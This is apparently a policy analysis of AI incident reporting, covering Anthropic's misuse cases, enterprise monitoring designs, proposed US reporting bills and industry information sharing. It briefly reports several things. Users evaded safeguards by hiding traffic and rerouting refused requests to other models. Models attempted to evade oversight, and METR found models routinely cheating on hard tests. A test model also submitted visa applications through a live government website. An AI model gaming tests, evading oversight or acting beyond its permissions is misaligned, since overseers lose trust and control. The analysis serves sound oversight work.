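On 10 September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research on pathogens or toxins with possible uses in both medicine and weapons. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries and did not claim that the scientists intended harm. McPhillips's headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, overstates the evidence. Anthropic's filters blocked requests in the first case and confined a researcher to weaker models in the second, but largely let the work through in the other three.

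The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a service with zero data retention to hide what its users were asking, and its developers got more access through resellers.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the traffic, and informed government authorities and the other AI developers affected. The operator regained access within days. It later changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' models. A ban at one company can move the work to another, so the other developers needed the warning at least as much as the government did.

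Anthropic says it shared intelligence about its September cases with authorities "where appropriate". It doesn't specifically mention telling a government about the other four biological cases, so outsiders can't tell whether any government heard about them. In the two cases about toxins, Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its restrictions on where people may use Claude, which was much easier to establish than a scientist's intentions.

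Intent poses the same difficulty for reporting rules. Neither the state laws nor the EU Act would clearly have required a report of these cases, because none is known to have harmed anyone. But a duty to report all suspicious research would produce many useless reports. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A better rule would require a report only if a serious concern remains after the developer's biologists have investigated. The report should go confidentially to one designated office with scientists who can judge it.

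The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that nobody outside Anthropic can verify its claims. That is true of the published account, which had to leave out the details needed to check them. A confidential report would also partly address this criticism, because government scientists could examine the prompts without publishing them.

Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban "superintelligent" AI, objected that the public is relying on companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) reports that Andrew Weber, a former US official responsible for defence against such weapons, would allow only trusted researchers to use models this capable. Anthropic also favours trusted access for this kind of work. Vetting would leave fewer users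 to monitor, but reports would still be necessary because someone could steal or borrow a trusted researcher's login.

### Monitoring without keeping the data

Anthropic responded to the misuse of its models by keeping more data, and business customers objected. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* dates the company's compromise with them, a plan called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, to 1 September 2026. The plan is to store monitoring data in customers' own cloud storage, which they can also encrypt with their own keys.

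Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of each customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen keys and attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities. Because it looks at many sessions together, it could detect an attack split into harmless-looking tasks. It alerts the customer and is supposed to work the same way for direct and cloud customers.

Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank classed as globally systemically important. They didn't want another company holding their data, because they would have to notify their own clients and change contracts. Some also handle privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. These are good reasons for the customer's own staff to review alerts.

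The system suits stolen keys well. The customer can ask an employee whether unusual activity was theirs, and cancel the key if it wasn't. But some misuse could still go unseen or unreported:

- If a criminal uses keys from five customers, each customer's staff see only the alerts about their own traffic. Anthropic has not said whether its software compares customers.
- If the customer is itself the wrongdoer, the alert goes to the people it is about.
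- An intruder who controls the customer's cloud account might read or delete the logs. In one attack described in Anthropic's September report, criminals went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
- The customer may discipline an employee who used Claude to attack another company and never tell that company.

Help Net Security points out that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank can do this around the clock, but a smaller firm may leave an alert unread over a weekend.

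Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. These models share an underlying model with the more restricted Mythos line. Filters still check each request, but nobody keeps the data needed to connect requests over time.

Axios reports that OpenAI's alternative lets customers keep the data on their own systems or have OpenAI store it encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI would receive a safety signal but not the prompts, so it could call a customer that had ignored a problem. It still couldn't warn an outside victim, because the signal would not contain the victim's name.

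The two designs could work together. A contract could give the customer 24 hours to acknowledge an alert and require it to warn any outside victim it identifies. If the customer didn't respond in time, the developer would learn that an alert was outstanding, without seeing the prompts, and could suspend the account. This would protect confidential data in nearly all cases, but it would still depend on the customer being honest about what it found.

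### Who should report when the deployer is involved

In one case in Anthropic's September report, the customer was a victim. Criminals stole a company's AI access keys from its software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The company, as the key's owner, would have looked like the attacker in the developer's logs.

In such a case the developer should suspend the key as soon as it suspects theft, then call the owner. It should also warn the retail chain directly, because the owner may have no record of what the thief typed. The supplier that lost the key has to tell its other customers, since the thief may have taken their keys too. If each company waits for another to give these warnings, the attacks continue.

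A careless deployer has more reason to stay quiet. Microsoft's customer agreement makes the customer responsible for any use of its account that breaks the terms. A company that left a key on a public website might therefore cancel the key without telling Microsoft how long it had been exposed. Hosts could offer not to hold customers responsible for misuse that happens after they report a lost key. Customers would still be responsible for earlier misuse, so they would have a reason to protect their keys and a strong reason to report a loss early.

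The EU's coming requirement that deployers tell providers about serious incidents will do little good if the deployer has no monitoring or doesn't want to admit a mistake. A developer or host that has evidence of harm to outsiders should be required to tell the people affected, whether or not the deployer has reported the incident.

Nobody can rely on a deployer to report its own wrongdoing. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a China-based studio was using Claude to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. In two weeks, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

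Anthropic banned the accounts, told the other AI developers whose models the studio used, and gave Apple and Google details about the apps. It was right not to warn the studio, because a warning would have helped the studio hide. But Anthropic's published report doesn't mention notifying the 25,000 people directly, and some of them had told the personas about serious illness. The report names many of the apps, but few dating-app users read threat intelligence. Apple and Google could more easily reach people who had installed the apps.

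### Privacy and the incentive not to look

The banks and other regulated companies that wanted zero data retention have a strong case. Stored prompts can contain medical records or plans for a merger, and an intruder can steal anything a developer keeps. Automated systems also make mistakes. Of about 398,000 appeals against Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026, about 42,000 succeeded. A mistaken report to a government could end a scientist's career, which is far worse than the nuisance of losing an account.

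Anthropic's cases support its argument for keeping data, but the company is defending its own policy. Anthropic (2026) has also proposed that governments require developers to disclose risks and incidents continually.

The duty to report child sexual abuse material shows that mandatory reporting can work when the trigger is clear. American law requires online services to report this material to a national clearing house when they find it. Anthropic made 15,079 of these reports in the first half of 2026, and in 84% of them its software had matched a file with one already known. Matching files requires little judgement about the user's intentions. Biological research and hacking have no equivalent list of known files, so the same approach would produce far more mistakes.

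The figures also depend on which services a company monitors. Anthropic describes this detection as covering its own services, so readers can infer little from the total about customers who use Claude through other companies.

If a company has to report only the incidents it knows about, it can also benefit from knowing less. A developer that monitors closely will have more incidents to report, and more bad publicity, than one that keeps no records. Anthropic has published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons, and says that, as far as it knows, no other company has done the same. A reader could conclude that Claude is unusually dangerous, when the difference may be that Anthropic looked for misuse and published what it found.

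This problem is worse with open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor their use at all. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit these models. They argued that open models help defenders and allow people to find and fix flaws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open weights seem at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. CBS News' account of the Kimi test supports his concern about safeguards but doesn't settle whether the benefits to defenders are greater. Making whoever runs a copy responsible for reporting also has a limit, because a criminal who runs one won't report.

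For models that developers and hosts run themselves, a law could weaken the incentive not to look for misuse without requiring them to read every prompt. It could make them publish how much of their traffic they monitor over time, how much they check only as it arrives, and how much only the customer can review. Officials could then tell whether a company reports few incidents because few occur or because it keeps few logs.

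## Proposals for a federal reporting duty and for sharing between companies

No federal law yet requires every leading AI developer to tell the government when someone steals a model. Two House bills from the summer of 2026 would require this, even if the theft has not caused an injury, which the state laws require before a developer must report. But both bills put the duty on developers, so a hosting company that discovers a theft could usually still decide not to report it.

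### Two bills in the House

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the first bill on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* carries his announcement, in which he argues that the government has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model.

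Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, followed on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act, which has five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill comes from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Besides incident reporting, it covers published safety plans, outside audits and emergency orders to suspend a dangerous model.

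The table compares the texts of the House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and its *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that the Commerce Department designates, using capability or other thresholds | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Weights trigger | Unauthorised access, theft, or an attempt with a credible prospect of success | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration |
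| Usual deadline | 7 days from knowing or reasonably believing that it happened | 72 hours from having enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| Urgent cases | Sooner, on terms that Commerce sets | 24 hours, to law enforcement, for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in |
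| Public records | Exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws | No express exemption for incident reports |
| Use against the developer | Barred, except to enforce the reporting duty itself | No bar |
| State reporting laws | No clause displacing them | Displaced |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million for each day of a violation | $1 million for each day of a violation |

After the break-in through Tern, the fictional supplier of monitoring software, the developer knew by 12 June that someone had reached the server holding its weights, but not whether anyone had taken them. Under Moran's bill, it would probably have to report by 19 June, because a credible attempt is enough. The FRONTIER Act would set an earlier deadline of 15 June, but the developer could argue that reaching the server isn't the same as accessing the weights. The FRONTIER Act should cover attempts too.

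Dropping the injury condition also fixes the 24-hour rule that the FRONTIER Act shares with the state laws. A developer that learned thieves were about to use its stolen model against a hospital would have to tell the police within 24 hours, even if nobody had been hurt yet.

The FRONTIER Act uses a computing threshold to determine which developers it covers, while Moran's bill relies on the Commerce Department to designate models. A computing threshold is easy to apply, but some models below it will probably become as dangerous as today's largest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that governments be able to update a threshold or replace the measure. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Under Moran's bill, Commerce could designate a smaller model, though a thief might take a new model before Commerce had designated it. The FRONTIER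 Act improves on the state laws by making small frontier developers liable to fines as well as large ones.

Moran's bill also covers much more than break-ins. Developers would have to report a model's attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access, which would cover the Hugging Face attack more clearly than California's law does. They would also have to report near misses that only luck kept from becoming serious, and capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or weapons. A developer might therefore have to file a report on every strong new model because it is good at finding software flaws. A government should have that information, but a capability isn't an incident, and officials could miss a report about stolen weights among many reports of this kind.

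In return, Moran's bill offers developers strong protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could use its information to regulate or punish the developer. Authorities could still act on evidence they found independently, or use a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The protection removes a reason for lawyers to delay a report, but it may go too far. If a report revealed that a developer had left its weights on a badly protected server, officials who ordered the developer to fix the server would have to argue that they were preventing a risk rather than regulating the developer.

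The FRONTIER Act is weaker on confidentiality. It requires officials to restrict access to incident reports, but its express exemption from public records law covers only material from independent safety assessments. Developers would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. State attorneys general who opted in would also hold copies, possibly under different disclosure rules. Congress could fix this by copying the exemption from Moran's bill.

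### Replacing the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill would federalise the existing frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), although the word "new" could be read as sparing them.

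Replacing state duties with the federal one would mostly improve the reporting of weight theft, because the federal trigger is wider. But Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to create a reporting channel, and the bill sets no such delay for displacing state duties. Developers might therefore have no office to report to for up to six months.

ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that preemption of state law in the original draft would have ended after three years. The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date, so states couldn't restore their own reporting duties if federal officials neglected the reports. State attorneys general could still sue developers that failed to report.

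Neither bill has become law. Moran's doesn't appear to have advanced since June. Saxena reports that in September the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Preemption had drawn the most opposition to the original draft.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The statement doesn't have the force of a statute, so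 the process will probably depend on companies' cooperation.

### Deciding beforehand what counts as an incident

Both bills leave developers to decide during an emergency whether an event fits a legal definition. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a three-phase regime in which developers would do much of this assessment before releasing a model.

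In the first, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system won't pose a threat to national security once the public can use it. One claim might be that the model can't help someone without security training attack the electricity grid. Any event that weakens a claim in the case is an incident. If an untrained person used the model to prepare such an attack, the developer would have to report it even if the attack failed.

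In the second phase, the developer must notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency then coordinates any emergency containment. In Ortega's example, a developer discovers that an attacker has used its model to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid company, and phones the agency six hours later. Officials warn the grid company so that it can protect its employees. The two bills don't require the government to give such warnings.

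In the third phase, the agency tries to prevent a repeat of the incident. It can demand logs and access to the model to find the cause, then order changes at every developer with the same weakness. In the example, the agency finds that the attacker used a new trick to get past a safety filter and requires other developers to test their models against that trick.

Ortega takes most of this from American rules in nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences:

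| Part of the proposal | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Report events that harmed nobody | A nuclear plant reported in 2024 that a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, though no accident was in prospect |
| Notify within 24 hours | Nuclear plants have between 1 and 24 hours; laboratories have 24 hours after an organism escapes containment; airlines must report accidents immediately |
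| Let the government contain the threat | The aviation regulator closed American airspace on 11 September 2001 |
| Investigate, then change everyone's rules | The nuclear regulator put resident inspectors in every plant after the Three Mile Island accident |

Ortega argues that these sectors are good models because the worst accident in any of them, as in AI, could kill thousands of people within months. That supports strict reporting but doesn't show that the same definitions will work. Nuclear operators report the failure of named equipment, whereas deciding whether an event "weakens a claim" takes judgement, and Ortega leaves open how strong the evidence must be. Developers could also report less by claiming less. Ortega suggests that the agency might review each case before release and insist on some broad claims, which would help but give the agency much more work.

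The paper doesn't discuss weight theft, but its definition could cover it well. A national security case may rely on the developer's filters and its power to ban users. Neither would restrain a thief with a separate copy, so the theft would immediately weaken the case. However, the proposal covers only publicly released systems, so it would not cover the theft of an unreleased model. Ortega notes that developers could, in principle, write cases for internal use too.

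### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

Companies can also warn one another without a law. The Frontier Model Forum has piloted its 2025 sharing agreement among six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities in frontier models, such as ways around their safeguards or ways to corrupt their training data
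- threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, including who the attackers may be and the technical traces they leave
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, all limited to safety and security. They can use it to detect threats, monitor for misuse, find flaws in their own systems, test models and improve safeguards. They can also use it to close known safety gaps in training, prepare incident response plans, do safety research and write internal policies. These limits should make a company less afraid that a rival will use its warning to build a better product. The Forum says it also designed the arrangement to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

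After the break-in through Tern, a member could tell the others about the malware so they could check their own systems for it. But the permitted uses don't clearly include warning a supplier or customer outside the group. Even the permitted use for incident response is about preparing plans in advance. If Tern's two other customers weren't members, the developers that knew about the malware might be unsure whether they could warn those customers. The Forum should state that members may warn anyone whose systems appear to be at risk.

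The Forum says sharing in the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms and helped produce resources for dealing with misuse. Its account gives no examples or figures, so outsiders can't tell how many attacks the sharing helped stop. The Forum plans to include other frontier developers and explore sharing with governments.

### The case for an AI sharing centre

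Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, through which companies exchange warnings about attacks. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted wanted similar dedicated channels for AI, linking developers, other companies and government. Among AI security priorities, they ranked information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues argue that a few private developers face attacks from foreign governments that no company can deal with alone.

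A centre could include the smaller hosts, software suppliers and testing contractors that the Forum's pilot leaves out. Its staff could also remove customers' names and compare warnings. In the distillation example, this would have let them match Larch's accounts at all three sellers.

Wider membership would make companies more cautious about what they share, because dishonest resellers might join. The centre could send urgent technical warnings to everyone affected but share details about attackers and models only with a smaller, vetted group.

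In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. Of the October 2026 steps that Hoefer describes, Michael's process is for telling federal officials about incidents, while the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the day after his appointment are voluntary advice on preparing for and responding to incidents. A host would still need some way to warn the developer and other companies.

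Companies also need legal protection when they share. According to ABA Banking Journal, the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 offers liability, privacy and antitrust protections for sharing information about vulnerabilities and incidents. Its sharing provisions first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived them only for limited periods, so a company should check that they are in force before relying on them. The draft Great American AI Act would have renewed the law, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't include the renewal.

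The protections were written for cyber threats. Even when they are in force, they suit a warning about the malware on Tern's laptop but probably don't cover a warning that a model can help design a pathogen, which the Forum's members may want to share just as urgently. Congress should make the protections permanent and specify which AI risks they cover.

### Broad or narrow triggers

The Frontier Model Forum wants narrow reporting triggers because they would limit the number of reports, and because vague triggers lead companies to report different things, which officials can't compare. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI want broader triggers that cover theft before anyone is hurt.

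The Forum wants definitions that are specific and that companies can apply consistently. Copying a frontier model's weights without permission is about as specific as an AI incident can be, so the Forum's own standard supports the Institute's position on weight theft. The reporting trigger would need only an exception for trivial access, which neither bill clearly has.

The Forum's worry about the volume of reports applies much more strongly to the list of model behaviours in Moran's bill. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR finding that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. If developers had to file a separate report every time a model tried to get around a safeguard, Commerce could receive far more reports than its staff could read. Quarterly summaries would work better for behaviour that recurs and does no harm.

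Arnold and Llerena would also give an agency limited power to revise the reporting rules. Officials could add a new kind of incident, or stop requiring reports of a kind they had come to understand. This would answer part of the Forum's objection, since the agency could narrow a trigger that proved too broad. Moran's bill lets Commerce add kinds of incident but not remove any. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce ask for more detail in each report but not change the list of incidents.

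The disagreement about deadlines is smaller. Arnold and Llerena would accept a minimal first notice, and the Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause. Neither bill requires a finished analysis in the first report. Moran's bill requires what the developer knows at the time, followed by updates, and the FRONTIER Act requires little more than the date and the reason the event counts as an incident. The Forum's objection is therefore a poor reason to lengthen the 72-hour deadline, and the seven days allowed by Moran's bill are too long when a model has been stolen.

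Arnold and Llerena also want regular reports on models that developers use only internally, and the FRONTIER Act comes close to this. Large developers would send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. Officials who had read these summaries could better judge how serious a theft was.

The Forum is right to worry that sharing a warning could create legal trouble. Moran's bill protects reports and anything written solely to prepare them, but not a message to another company. If a developer told the other members about a near miss, a regulator could use that message as evidence that the developer knew of a reportable incident and failed to report it. Congress could extend the protection to warnings between companies, as long as developers still had to report a theft to the government after warning their peers.

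### When a host discovers the theft

In the earlier example of a theft from a host, the host accepted at hour 24 that someone had copied a developer's weights. It told the developer at hour 48, and only because their contract required it to. The table shows what would happen next under each proposal, assuming the proposal covered the developer and the model.

| Proposal | Who would have to hear | Who else might hear |
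|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce by hour 216, or sooner in an urgent case | Other agencies, if Commerce shares the report |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce by hour 120, and state attorneys general who have opted in | Nobody named in the reporting clauses |
| Ortega's regime | A government agency by hour 72 | Companies that can help contain the threat |
| Frontier Model Forum's agreement | Nobody | The other members, if the developer shares a warning |
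| Arnold and Llerena's recommendations | The government, by a deadline that the law would set | Other vulnerable companies, if officials warn them |

Ortega's regime would involve the government soonest. The Forum's agreement could warn other large developers even faster, since a member can share a warning as soon as it has one. The Institute's recommendations would do most for smaller companies with the same weakness, because officials would have the power to warn those companies. But the host's other customers, such as the bank in the example, would still find out only if someone chose to tell them.

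All of these results also depend on the host telling the developer, though Moran's bill may contain an accidental exception. It requires a covered developer to report incidents "related to a covered model", without specifying that the model must be the developer's own. Under a literal reading, a cloud company that also trained covered models would have to report the theft of another developer's model from its machines. In the example, it would have until hour 192 to do so. The FRONTIER Act rules out this reading of its own duty because it refers to a frontier model "of such developer".

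A host could report voluntarily through the FRONTIER Act's public channel. It would have stronger grounds for reporting than under state laws, because copying the weights would itself be an incident under the bill. But officials wouldn't have to read the report or pass it to the developer. States might also struggle to fill the gap, since the bill's limits on state law protect any company that builds or owns an AI model, including the largest cloud companies.

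Either bill could solve this by adding a clause that requires any company holding a copy of a covered model's weights to tell the developer within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting unauthorised access, or to tell Commerce if it can't reach the developer. The developer in the example would then hear about the suspected access by hour 48, whatever its contract said. If the clause also covered companies that monitor a host's network, the subcontractor that noticed the strange transfer at hour 10 would have to report it by hour 34.
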